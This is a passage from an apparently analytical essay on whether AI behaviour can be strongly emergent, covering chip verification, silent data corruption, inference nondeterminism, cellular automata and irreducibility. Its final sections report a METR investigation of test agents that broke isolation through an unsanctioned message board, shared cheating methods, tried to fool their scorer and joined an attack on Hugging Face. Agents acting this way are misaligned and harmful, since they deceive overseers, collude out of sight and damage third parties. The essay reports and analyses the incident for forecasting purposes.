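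Ellis relies on the same sources to answer the most direct objection to his view, which is that someone who knew the position and momentum of every particle could predict everything the computer did. He answers that quantum events are random and that chaotic systems magnify errors too small to measure. He cites the physicist Michael Berry's remark that after about 120 collisions, a billiard ball's path would depend on the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the universe. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could predict the world from its particles. But they apply equally to billiard balls, which run no program, so they do not show that programs make computers unpredictable.

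### Emergence relative to a base

Chalmers defines strong emergence with respect to a low-level domain, so the verdict can change with what the domain includes. In his 2012 essay, Ellis wrote the causes of a computer's output as a single relation:

$$(\text{laws of physics, computer structure, software, data}) \rightarrow \text{output}.$$

For the bubble sort example, here is what follows if a forecaster has only some of the items on the left.

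| **What the forecaster knows** | **What follows** |
|---|---|
| The laws that govern electrons | Nothing about lists. The same laws hold in rocks. |
| The laws and the hardware | The machine can run any program that fits in its memory, so it might sort a list, print it or delete it. |
| The laws, the hardware and the program | The machine will put any list it receives in ascending order. |
| The laws, the hardware, the program and the list 5, 2, 4 | The output will be 2, 4, 5. |

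Ellis is right that the branching logic doesn't follow from physical laws alone. But by that standard the position of Mars is strongly emergent too, since calculating it requires knowing where Mars was earlier as well as Newton's laws. Ellis could answer that a program is a different sort of thing from a position, because countless arrangements of particles could store bubble sort, and only someone with the concept of sorting could say what they have in common. This is a good reason to explain computers in terms of programs, but predicting what a computer will do doesn't require that concept. Anyone who knows exactly which charges are in memory has the program and the data, even without recognising them as such.

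For an AI system, full knowledge corresponds to the bottom row of the table. The argument about transistors does not show that the output is strongly emergent relative to that base. The output would be strongly emergent only if it did not follow from the machine's program, inputs and hardware.

### Neural networks as emergent systems

People who apply the idea of emergence to neural networks usually start with parts at a much higher level than electrons. Daria Kim's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024) treats the numbers in the network as the parts. Kim is a legal scholar, not the philosopher who devised the exclusion argument. In her account, the emergent property is the network's capacity to make a prediction from data it has not seen before. A single artificial neuron cannot do this, just as a single brick does not provide shelter.

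Daria Kim calls this capacity weakly emergent. Each layer of the network calculates its numbers from those of the layer before, so each layer's numbers determine the next layer's. Strong emergence, as she uses the term, would require a new top-down force that the parts lack. She rules this out because a computer cannot violate its instructions and the same inputs under the same conditions give the same output. She admits that reproducing the conditions may be infeasible in practice if the system takes its random numbers from a natural source.

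Ellis would have no reason to disagree with her about any particular output. They reach opposite conclusions largely because they treat different things as the lowest level. She starts from the weights, which he counts as part of the software and data that direct the electrons.

Daria Kim thinks the word does harm because it encourages people to imagine that an AI system has acquired a mind of its own and distracts them from the "increasingly dispersed and distanced human causation" behind the system, which she thinks lawyers should examine. Her warning is fair, but her claim that the capacity is "reductively explainable" needs qualifying. Her argument shows that the numbers determine the output, but not that anyone can explain it in terms people understand, and she acknowledges limited insight into how the numbers translate into meaning.

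In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Vladimír Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, comes closer to claiming strong emergence for AI. He writes that there is no satisfactory way, "in principle and even more so in practice", to deduce a network's ability to generalise from a description of what each neuron does. An ability such as recognising cats is spread across the weights, and no single neuron or layer has it. Havlík also cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one weight by about $10^{-10}$ before training can alter the result as much as starting with new random weights.

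Havlík also argues from other sciences. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone can derive the laws of heat from the motion of molecules without assuming something from the higher level. He takes such gaps between parts and wholes to be a general feature of nature and expects networks to have them too.

Yet he also says that the indeterminism of neural networks is only apparent, and that in theory a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. He compares networks to cellular automata and borrows the phrase "underivability except by simulation" from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who used it to define weak emergence. So when Havlík says that nobody can deduce an ability, he seems to mean that no analytical method can derive it from the neurons, and that people have to train the network to discover it. A superbeing that worked through the training step by step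 would have deduced the ability in Chalmers's sense.

Summers and Dinneen's result doesn't change this. It is another butterfly effect, and a developer can know the starting weights exactly because the computer stores every digit. The comparison with heat is also weaker than it looks, since a network's code specifies every interaction between its neurons, so no approximation is needed. The deduction will fail if the description of the neurons leaves out their connections, but for the same reason that nobody can predict a sorting machine without its program.

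### "Strong" as hard to model

Thomas Schmickl, a biologist at the University of Graz, uses the term even more loosely. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022), he calls a property strongly emergent if no consistent model built from the low-level rules can explain and predict it. He does not count running the system as such a model.

Schmickl's example comes from the Game of Life. He filled boards of 201 by 201 cells at random, with starting densities from 0 to 100 per cent, and ran 30 boards at each percentage for 5,000 steps. When between about 7 and 70 per cent of the cells were live at the start, the great majority of boards ended with about 2.9 per cent live. He then tried to derive this figure from the rules. He reasoned that the population should grow when cells have three live neighbours on average and shrink when they have four or more. It should therefore settle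 where cells average about 3.5 live neighbours out of eight, which means 43.75 per cent of cells are live, about fifteen times the observed figure.

The estimate fails because live cells do not stay evenly mixed. They form patterns, some frozen and some active, and these affect what happens next. Schmickl sketched a more detailed model that divides the board into empty, frozen and active regions. It needed ten numerical values, and he could see no way to derive seven of them from the rules. An equation that biologists use for animal populations matched the runs well, but only after he had fitted it to them.

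Schmickl concludes that the final density is strongly emergent, and he proposes that scientists should assume strong emergence until someone finds a model. But the density, like the fate of the R pentomino, follows from the rules and the starting positions, so it is only weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense. On Schmickl's definition, a property that looked strongly emergent would turn out to be weakly emergent once somebody found a better model. His rough method did quite well on two games with slightly different rules, predicting 56 and 31 per cent where the runs gave about 51 and 27. His result is still a useful warning to forecasters, because he knew every rule exactly and was wrong by a factor of fifteen about something as simple as a total.

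*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses "emergence" to mean almost the opposite. There, emergence matters because it brings "an enormous cost saving" in describing, predicting and controlling a system, much as temperature and pressure let an engineer ignore individual molecules. Evidence of emergence in a language model could include internal abstractions that make prediction and problem solving more efficient. A model with this kind of emergence might be easier to forecast, if researchers could find the right abstractions.

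## Why digital chips leave little room for strongly emergent behaviour

A computer's output follows from its program and inputs only if the hardware does what the program specifies. Chip makers test for this before they sell a processor. In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) use this testing to argue that if consciousness changes what a physical system does, AI systems running on today's processors are not conscious. Most of their argument also applies to any strongly emergent power.

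### What chip makers verify

A processor's instruction set architecture specifies the instructions it can execute and the result each one must give. An instruction to add 2 and 3, for instance, must give 5. The required result does not depend on what the rest of the machine is doing, so it is 5 whether the processor is running a spreadsheet or a language model.

Engineers check a processor against its specification before and after manufacture. Beforehand, in functional verification, they use simulations, hardware emulators and formal proofs to make sure that the planned circuits would give the right results. They have to allow for quantum effects such as electrons tunnelling through the thin insulating layer at a transistor's gate, and the design must keep this leakage from changing any result. After manufacture, they test the actual chips, in post-silicon verification.

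Digital circuits also tolerate small disturbances, because they treat a whole range of voltages as the same digit. One of Kleiner and Ludwig's examples is a charged capacitor that drains through a resistor. If the starting voltage is $V_0$, the resistance $R$ and the capacitance $C$, the voltage after time $t$ is

$$V(t) = V_0\,e^{-t/RC}.$$

At $t = RC$ the voltage has fallen to 36.8 per cent of $V_0$. If warming raises the resistance by one per cent, the voltage at that moment is 37.2 per cent of $V_0$. A circuit that reads anything below half of $V_0$ as a 0 gives the same digit in both cases. An influence on the voltage, emergent or not, can change the computation only if it pushes the voltage across the threshold.

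### The theorem

Kleiner and Ludwig call consciousness "dynamically relevant" if a conscious system changes over time differently than it would without consciousness. In their comparison, a heavy box in the boot is dynamically relevant to a car's motion because it changes how the car takes a corner, while the colour of the seats is not.

In outline, the argument has three premises:

1. Verification rules out or suppresses any effect that would change a processor's computation.
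2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, something changes that system's computation.
3. AI systems run on verified processors.

It follows that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig think a brain could still be both deterministic and conscious, because nobody designed it to follow a formal specification that leaves consciousness out.

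Premise 2 needs the most support, since consciousness might push a few electrons around without changing any digit. The formal proof deals with this case. Let $k$ stand for the course a system takes through its states. The specification prescribes one course, $k_{\text{comp}}$. The lowest-level theory, in practice quantum theory, predicts a course $k_{\text{F}}$, and the system actually takes the course $k^*$. A vertical bar means that we describe a course only in terms of its digits. Functional verification is supposed to ensure that

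$$k_{\text{F}}|_{\text{comp}} = k_{\text{comp}},$$

and post-silicon verification that

$$k^*|_{\text{comp}} = k_{\text{comp}}.$$

Suppose that consciousness is dynamically relevant at the lowest level, so that every conscious system departs from $k_{\text{F}}$, and that some AI system is conscious. By the two equations, $k^*$ and $k_{\text{F}}$ have the same digits, so they can differ only in details that don't change the digits. But Kleiner and Ludwig define the question of AI consciousness so that the answer depends only on the computation. A system that followed $k_{\text{F}}$ exactly would carry out the same computation, so it would be conscious too, which contradicts the assumption that every conscious system departs from $k_{\text{F}}$. They also prove that if consciousness is dynamically relevant to a higher-level theory, such as one in neuroscience, it is dynamically relevant to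 the lowest-level theory as well, so the same contradiction follows in all the other cases.

Kleiner and Ludwig acknowledge that their proof assumes, and doesn't show, that consciousness is dynamically relevant. They were more confident in an earlier version, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023), where they called the reason for this assumption very good, "if not compelling". The reason is that scientists study consciousness through people's reports. In a typical experiment, someone presses a button when she sees a brief image. If her experience didn't affect whether she pressed it, the presses would be no evidence about her experience.

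This supports a weaker claim than the theorem requires. A physicalist can say that the experience is a pattern of brain activity and that this pattern causes the finger to move. The experience then makes a difference to the report, even though every particle in the brain follows quantum theory. Under the theorem's assumption, every conscious system departs from $k_{\text{F}}$, so a conscious brain must violate the predictions of quantum theory. Kleiner and Ludwig count the global neuronal workspace theory, which ties consciousness to a network of neurons with long-range connections, among the theories that imply dynamical relevance. Someone who accepts the workspace theory and thinks neurons obey ordinary physics has no reason to accept the theorem's assumption.

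The same objection applies to Kleiner and Ludwig's conclusion about interpretability. They say that if an AI system states that it is conscious, its consciousness cannot have caused the statement. A physicalist who thinks consciousness is a kind of computation would reply that the computation could well have caused it.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) summarises the theorem in a footnote and leaves open whether the physical events in a chip's registers have the causal organisation it requires of a candidate for consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines into a table. The theorem is not one of them, though the paper says the list isn't complete.

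### From consciousness to other emergent powers

Kleiner and Ludwig note that strong emergence implies dynamical relevance, because new higher-level powers would change what the parts do. But they state their theorem only for consciousness. The rest of this section extends it.

An AI system's behaviour consists of digits, which encode the text it writes and the commands it sends to other programs. If a strongly emergent power changed that behaviour, at least one digit would differ at some step from what the chips' specification prescribes. So if the chips follow their specification at every step, no strongly emergent power changes the behaviour.

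This version is in some ways more secure than the original. It doesn't need the claim that consciousness depends only on the computation, since a power that acted below the level of the digits would never affect the text. The physicalist's objection doesn't apply either, because a configurational law is by definition a departure from the laws of the parts. This version doesn't cover emergent qualities that have no effect on behaviour, but those don't affect forecasts.

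The phrase "at every step" is the weak point. Engineers test processors with test programs, not with every AI system that will ever run on them. Kleiner and Ludwig reason that what holds for single processors also holds for large systems, because the output of one processor is the input of the next. Someone who believes in configurational laws would deny this inference. On that view, ten thousand chips could each pass every test alone and still depart from the specification when running one very large model together, just as nobody could have predicted the solid square in the altered Game of Life from small patterns.

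Verification therefore cannot establish that a new kind of system will follow the specification. It shows that chips have followed the specification in a great many other arrangements, and it gives engineers a precise definition of what would count as a departure. To find out whether AI systems depart from it, engineers have to observe those systems while they run.

### Errors that get past verification

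Chips sometimes depart from their specifications. Kleiner and Ludwig think consciousness is unlikely to act through these failures. They expect its effects to be systematic, appearing whenever a system is conscious, while the errors that verification misses are probably mostly random. If those errors are mostly random, the same argument would apply to other emergent powers.

A hardware fault can produce a wrong result without raising an alarm, so the machine continues with the wrong number. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that these faults can get past error-correcting codes, the extra bits that computers store with their data to detect changes. For example, if a faulty circuit calculates 2 + 3 = 7 and the computer then stores the 7 correctly, the extra bits will match the 7 and the memory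 check will not detect an error.

Training runs for large models are a good place to look for such errors, because thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks or months. *TrainSDC* (2026), which proposes a way to protect training from these errors, reports that the developers of Google's Gemini models estimated in 2023 that silent corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. If a run used 10,000 chips, each doing $10^{14}$ operations a second, they would do about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a week. One event among so many operations is extremely rare, although a single event can spoil more than one operation, and the estimate may miss errors that had no visible effect.

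But rare errors can still matter. *TrainSDC* reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage, and that the errors with the largest immediate effect are not always the most harmful. An emergent power that acted only once a week could therefore change how a model turned out. For Kleiner and Ludwig's reply, it matters more whether the errors are random than how rare they are.

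Hardware faults are not entirely random. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* describes intermittent faults that can return under particular temperatures, workloads or power fluctuations. But such a fault depends on the physical condition of one device, so it should disappear when engineers move the same computation to a healthy chip. An emergent power that belonged to the model's high-level state should remain after the move.

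Telling the two apart could be difficult in practice. A model that does more work on hard questions may also heat its chips more, so faults caused by heat would seem to depend on the subject of the conversation. Many of the experiments can't help, because the researchers introduce the faults themselves and so get no independent evidence about when real ones occur. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption*, for example, uses simulated faults because researchers can rarely train a model on faulty hardware and find such hardware hard to control. Simulation is still a sensible way to study how errors affect training.

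### When the specification is looser

Kleiner and Ludwig conclude that if a specification fixes only the probability of each result, consciousness could influence which results come up but not change their probabilities. They doubt that this is enough freedom for effects as systematic as those they expect.

Language models usually don't offer even this much freedom, because their pseudo-random number generator runs on a verified chip like the rest of the program. A developer could replace it with a physical source of randomness, such as electrical noise. In the support assistant from Hydari and Iqbal's tutorial, an emergent power might then decide which customers reached a human. But if it sent half of them to a human when the model's probability was 0.202, anyone who counted would notice. If it kept all the frequencies right, its choices would be no harder to forecast than ordinary chance.

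Quantum computers may leave more room for strongly emergent behaviour. Kleiner and Ludwig point out that engineers have not settled how to verify them, and any method will probably rely on measurement, which quantum theory does not define precisely. On the view that consciousness causes the sudden jump at measurement, its effects might pass verification. If consciousness has nothing to do with measurement, verification would probably exclude its effects, as it does on an ordinary chip.

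Analogue chips are a less exotic case. They compute with continuous quantities, so a voltage can represent a number directly instead of standing for 0 or 1. In the capacitor circuit, 36.8 and 37.2 per cent would then be different answers. No two components are exactly alike, and their properties drift with temperature, so the specification can only require a result within some tolerance. A chip with an emergent effect smaller than the tolerance would still pass every test. If several layers of the network magnified the effect, the final answer could change even though each component stayed within its limits.

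Fully knowing an analogue system would also require measuring its particular chip. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed "mortal computation", in which some computations may be tied to one piece of hardware, as Ma and Kanai explain. A developer then couldn't predict a system's output by running its program on another machine. But this would be a practical limit on copying and measuring, and would give no reason to suspect a new law.

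Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of neurons, often by sending brief pulses. The argument applies unchanged to digital neuromorphic chips, but it is weaker for analogue ones because verification rules out less. Ma and Kanai say that researchers should judge analogue and neuromorphic hardware on its own terms instead of assuming that it is like a digital processor, which seems right for emergent powers as well as for consciousness. However, a looser specification only leaves open the possibility of an unknown influence, and noise and heat are already familiar explanations for variation within the tolerance.

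Digital processors can also leave some details unspecified. When many cores add their results to the same number in memory, some instructions guarantee that every addition will happen but not in which order. Something could influence the order without violating any specification, and this could change the output, because rounding can make the total depend on the order of the additions.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

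Rounding is also why the same prompt can get different answers at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example of how much the order of additions can matter:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

In the first sum, rounding wipes out the 0.1. The effect is usually much smaller, but it is easy to produce. Thinking Machines added the numbers $10^{-10}$, $10^{-5}$, 0.01 and 1 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the computer gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

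The many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, but this order does not normally affect the answers of a running language model. It is a common explanation for the varying answers, and if it were the cause, the answers would depend on a choice that the specification leaves open. But running a model normally involves no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a processor, it got bit-for-bit identical results every time. Training is different, because one common routine does include a step that depends on the order.

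The server's answers vary because the size of the batch varies. When a batch holds many requests, the software can give each core entire sums. When it holds few, the software may split each sum among several cores to avoid leaving some idle, then add up the partial totals, which changes the order of the additions. If the same set of requests came in again, the server would give the same answers.

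To test the explanation, Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let each response run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

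The company then replaced the routines that add numbers with versions that add them in the same order whatever the number of requests. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slows the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the fixed-order routines.

Changing the order of addition removed all of the variation, which is good evidence that the variation had nothing to do with emergence. A random influence strong enough to change a token would probably have shown up somewhere in a million tokens. But comparing runs would not reveal a regular influence, such as a configurational law that depended on the model's high-level state. Such a law would have acted the same way in every run, so all 1,000 identical answers could contain the same departure from the specification.

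### A test for emergent effects

Replaying a run bit for bit on a different type of hardware would reveal such a law only if the law depended on the first type of chip. If it depended on the computation, the second machine would enter the same high-level state and depart from the specification in the same way, so the two runs would match. Two copies of the altered Game of Life, for example, would both show the solid square. To detect the departure, someone would have to take a single cell, count its neighbours and apply the ordinary rules.

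A better test would therefore recompute the run in small pieces:

1. Fix the seed, the software and the order of every addition, so that each operation has one correct result down to the last bit.
2. Run the whole model and record the numbers that go into and come out of each operation.
3. Recompute the operations separately and in shuffled order on other hardware, so that no machine is ever in the high-level state of the whole model.
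4. Look for what any mismatches have in common.

Step 1 is harder than it sounds. Thinking Machines warns that different processors or software versions may give different values, even if each gives the same value every time. The experimenters would therefore need a reference program that fixed the order of addition on every machine they used. They would also need a control program that made the chips equally hot, such as the same model with its weights shuffled, to see whether it caused the same errors.

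| **When the mismatches occur** | **Likely explanation** |
|---|---|
| On one chip, with many different programs | A defect in that chip |
| At certain temperatures, workloads or power levels, including in the control | An intermittent hardware fault |
| When the order of addition or the software version changes | Rounding |
| In the same high-level state of the model on every type of chip, but never when machines recompute the pieces separately | Possibly a configurational law |

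Even a result of the last kind would need checking, since a bug in the recording software could produce the same pattern. If the pattern remained after those checks, researchers could vary the model's size and state to learn when the law applied, then use it in forecasts.

Engineers already do parts of this test, but to find and contain hardware faults rather than to look for errors that depend on a model's high-level state. *TrainSDC* lists defences against silent corruption that run a computation twice, recheck selected calculations or identify faulty devices. It also cites a study in which Ma and colleagues (2025) used faulty production hardware to trace errors through parts of a model, a single training step and a longer period of training. Running the whole computation twice could miss a configurational law for the same reason that a full replay could.

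This work might still turn up indirect evidence. If the model's state caused the mismatches, the same calculation would keep failing on healthy hardware after engineers replaced the suspect chip. They would probably notice this if it happened often, but they could mistake a very rare effect for an ordinary fault.

Experimenters could start by checking a random sample of a chip's operations against its specification. If one operation in a million departed from the specification, checking about three million would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one departure. That sample would almost certainly miss a strongly emergent power that acted once in $10^{15}$ operations. To rule out such a power in a particular run, experimenters would have to recompute the whole run piece by piece, which would take at least as much arithmetic as the run itself.

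## Behaviour that can be known only by running the system

A chip that follows its specification exactly can still surprise the people who programmed it. Conway knew every rule of his Game of Life but couldn't tell what the R-pentomino, a starting pattern of five cells, would do. Some philosophers and scientists think such surprises occur because the outcome of many ordinary computations can be found only by carrying them out. If that is true of AI systems, people could fail to foresee what a system will do even though no new law of nature is at work.

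### Emergence as a need for simulation

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) turned this idea into a definition for systems of many small parts, with rules that fix how the parts' states change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rules and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation". Simulating means applying the rules repeatedly and checking whether the state turns up.

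External conditions are whatever the rules don't supply. In the Game of Life, the only one is the starting arrangement. If a system is open, they also include everything that enters it, and if its rules involve chance, they include each random result. For a language model, the external conditions would include the prompt, the random seed and any web page the system reads.

Bedau's definition is narrower than Chalmers's, which requires only that a property be surprising and deducible. The glider is weakly emergent under Chalmers's definition but not Bedau's, because four frames are enough to predict its path. As far as anyone knows, the R pentomino is weakly emergent under both.

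Bedau argues that even a Laplacian calculator, though much faster than people, "would still need to simulate", so the need for simulation isn't due to human weakness. On Chalmers's view, going through the steps of the simulation would still count as deducing the result.

### Langton's ant

The computer scientist Christopher Langton devised an even simpler example in the 1980s. An "ant" stands on an endless grid of white squares, facing up, down, left or right. It has two rules:

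- On a white square, the ant turns right, paints the square black and moves forward one square.
- On a black square, the ant turns left, paints the square white and moves forward one square.

Here is what happens around the starting square, in the middle, if the ant faces up at first (`#` is black):

```
step 0    step 4    step 5    step 8

...       ...       ...       ##.
...       .##       ..#       #.#
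...       .##       .##       .##
```

For four steps the ant meets only white squares, so it walks round a two-by-two block and returns to its starting square. That square is now black, so at step 5 the ant turns left and paints it white. At step 8 the ant is back on the starting square, and the six black squares around it form a pattern that looks the same when turned upside down.

The ant's path is tidy at first, but it soon looks disorderly and stays that way for about 10,000 steps. Then the ant starts a 104-step cycle that moves it two squares horizontally and two vertically. It repeats this cycle for ever, building a straight diagonal band called the highway. People discovered the highway by running the program, not by deducing it from the two rules.

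From then on, we can predict the ant's path without running the system. The ant always has untouched white squares ahead of it, so each cycle must go like the last. After a million steps, it will have completed about 9,500 cycles and moved about 19,000 squares both horizontally and vertically.

People have tried many other starting boards, each with a limited number of black squares. The ant has built the highway every time, but nobody has proved that it always will.

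There is, however, a short proof that the ant can't stay inside a limited area for ever, whatever the starting board. If it did, it would eventually visit only squares that it keeps returning to. Take the rightmost square in the top row of those squares. The ant never goes to the square above it or the square to its right, so it must either arrive from the left and leave downwards, or arrive from below and leave to the left. Its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical, and getting back to a square takes an even number of moves, so it always arrives at this square from the same direction. If it arrives from the left, it must turn right to leave downwards, so the square must be white every time. If it arrives from below, it must turn left, so the square must be black every time. But each visit changes the square's colour, so the next visit would send the ant up or to the right, which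 contradicts the assumption.

That argument covers infinitely many boards that nobody has tried, and it doesn't involve running any of them. So even when people can discover a system's path only by running it, they can sometimes prove in advance that every possible path has certain properties.

In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain objects that Bedau's definition counts random disorder as emergent if people can derive it only by simulation. She adds the condition that the state must be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a square-by-square list. The highway meets this condition, but so does the disorderly stretch, because "start with a blank board and apply the two rules 5,000 times" completely describes the resulting board. The added condition seems to exclude disorder only when the starting board was also disordered.

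### Shortcuts and computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to predicting its outcome. He said in 2002 that predicting such a system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself" (quoted in Tabatabaei Ghomi, *Setting the Demons Loose*, 2022).

An example from Tabatabaei Ghomi shows what a shortcut is. One bacterium divides in two, every new bacterium does the same, and none die. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs $2^n - 1$ additions to reach generation $n$. A better program doubles the total $n$ times. A third calculates $2^n$ by repeated squaring, in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of $n$. For 30 generations, the first program does more than a billion additions, the second does 30 doublings and the third does seven multiplications.

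It is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether there is a shortcut for predicting it. Wolfram studied 256 simple cellular automata in which each row of cells determines the row below it. In Rule 90, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives this as an example of a rule that leads to random patterns, and if the first row is random, the rest does look like noise. But a cell is also black if exactly one of the cells two rows up and two places to its left and right is black, because the influence of the cell midway between them cancels out. The same is true for four rows and four places, then eight, and so on. To find the colour of a cell after 1,024 steps, a forecaster has to look at only two cells in the first row, while someone running the rule would have to fill in hundreds of thousands.

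The main evidence that any particular system is irreducible is that nobody has found a shortcut. Wolfram gives no formal proof, as Tabatabaei Ghomi points out, and relies on a conjecture that any process can perform every possible computation unless it settles into a constant or repeating pattern. Mathematicians have proved this ability for only a few automata. It implies that no single procedure can answer certain questions about all starting patterns, which is a different limit from irreducibility.

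Nobody has shown that the ant's disorderly stretch has no shortcut either. Any single outcome that someone has already worked out has a trivial shortcut, which is to write the answer down. A strict claim of irreducibility therefore has to be about how the amount of computation grows over a family of cases, such as finding the ant's position after any number of steps.

### Predicting less than everything

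Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that even a proof of irreducibility would rule out only perfect predictions, meaning those that cover every case, hold over unlimited time or get every detail right. Scientists usually accept much less. He thinks this creates a dilemma for people who define emergence by irreducibility. If only perfect predictions count, nearly everything in nature is unpredictable and therefore emergent, so calling something emergent distinguishes it from almost nothing. If approximate predictions count too, an irreducible system may still be predictable.

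Weather is a familiar example. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that forecasts fail beyond about ten days, but historical averages still allow statistical predictions. Schmickl's Game of Life boards were similar. He couldn't derive their final density from the rules, but after a few dozen runs, anyone could have guessed the next board's density fairly well without knowing where any live cell would be.

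Averages can also be unreliable. AI Impacts warns that the statistics of a chaotic system may themselves change unpredictably, and that some systems can settle into several different patterns of behaviour. Records of one pattern may then be little help in predicting another. An average also offers little reassurance if rare events do the damage. A model that gives a harmless answer 99.99 per cent of the time gives 10,000 harmful answers in a hundred million.

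### What a copy of the model can reveal

Running a copy of a language model on a known input is the kind of derivation Bedau has in mind. It takes one run, and the result can serve as a warning if the copy finishes before the original acts. For example, a company can have a model draft an email, read the draft, and then decide whether to send it.

Nobody has proved that language models are irreducible, and there seem to be partial shortcuts for predicting their behaviour. A small model can often predict the next token that a much larger one will produce. Engineers use this to speed up large models by having the small one draft several tokens, which the large one then checks at once. Wolfram says in Reason's interview *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024) that language turned out to be easier to predict than people had thought. An explanation of a model's inner workings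 could be another kind of shortcut.

In the same interview, Wolfram says that AI systems will sometimes do things people didn't think they wanted. If an AI is tied down until it does only what people want and can predict, he says, "it can't do very much". He is right about exact outputs, since there is little point in running a program if you already know its answer. But developers seldom need to know the exact output. A chess program is useful to a weaker player because that player can't foresee its moves, yet a few lines of code can guarantee that every move is legal. Similarly, bubble sort's output will be in ascending order whatever the list. Wolfram's trade-off is more serious for a property like harmlessness, because no one can write a few lines of code that recognise it.

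Running a copy of the system shows what it does on only one input at a time. A guarantee about every prompt would need something like the proof that the ant always leaves any limited area. Irreducibility isn't really the obstacle, because that proof holds whether or not there is a shortcut for predicting the ant's path, and checking every prompt would be impossible even if each answer were instant.

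### When the universe is too small

The physicist Paul Davies, in *The problem of what exists*, argues that limits on computation turn some weak emergence into strong emergence. He calls a system strongly emergent if even Laplace's demon couldn't predict it. He follows the physicist Rolf Landauer, who held that a law of physics makes sense only as a calculation that the real universe could carry out. Seth Lloyd estimates that the observable universe has a capacity of about $10^{120}$ bits and has processed no more than about $10^{120}$ bits since it began. A demon subject to those limits can't predict some complex systems even in principle. Davies thinks this leaves room for further laws of complex systems that are consistent with the laws of the parts.

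One of Davies's examples is a group of 400 entangled quantum particles. Describing their joint state can take about $2^{400}$ numbers, or $2.6 \times 10^{120}$. He therefore predicts that quantum computers with more than about 400 entangled components won't work as advertised. Another example is proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. Davies says the possibilities exceed the limit of $10^{120}$ at about 60 amino acids, close to the size of the smallest working protein. If he is counting sequences, this looks wrong, because $20^{60}$ is only about $10^{78}$, and the number doesn't pass $10^{120}$ until a chain has 93 amino acids.

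Davies acknowledges that the argument depends on Landauer's premise. Chalmers would reject it, because his superbeing has no limits on time or memory. One can also accept $10^{120}$ as a limit on what forecasters can do without concluding that the laws of nature are vague beyond that point.

Even if the premise is true, the argument doesn't show that the output of a digital AI system is strongly emergent. Any run that has happened used fewer operations than the universe has available, so the demon could repeat it. A complete table of a model's answers would exceed the limit, but as with Fritzman's argument about sodium, nobody needs the whole table to find one answer. The ant example shows that people can also sometimes settle a question about infinitely many cases without a table.

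### Why groups of agents are hard to rehearse

Running a copy beforehand is hardest when many agents interact. Each agent's input includes what the others have written, so a developer can't replay one agent without the others or a record of their messages. The order in which messages arrive can also matter. An accurate advance run would have to include the entire group and a replica of every service it can reach.

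Testing agents one at a time can be badly misleading. Suppose that each agent, working alone, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a certain way to cheat on its task. A hundred separate tests would probably turn up nothing. Among 1,200 agents working separately, about one will find the trick on average, and there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one does. If the agents can exchange messages, a single discovery lets all 1,200 use it. This result follows from the behaviour of single agents plus a way to communicate, without any configurational law, but only a tester who knows about the communication can work it out.

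OpenAI ran into this problem in July 2026 while testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

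Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They used the board mainly to share ways of cheating, and much of the joint work went into fooling the program that scored them. More than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours, and they soon divided the work among themselves. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. They began using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but gave the rest useful information.

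METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached. But the agents' coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and they didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, so an observer could have predicted with some confidence what the next agent would do. The start of the attack was much harder to predict, because it grew out of one agent's discovery, which hundreds of others took up within hours. When agents copy each other like this, their individual differences don't average out as they do in a large crowd of independent people, so one unusual agent can change what the whole group does.

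### How far the logs go

The investigators had 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. It estimated that the transcripts held a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The agents also communicated elsewhere, though probably not much.

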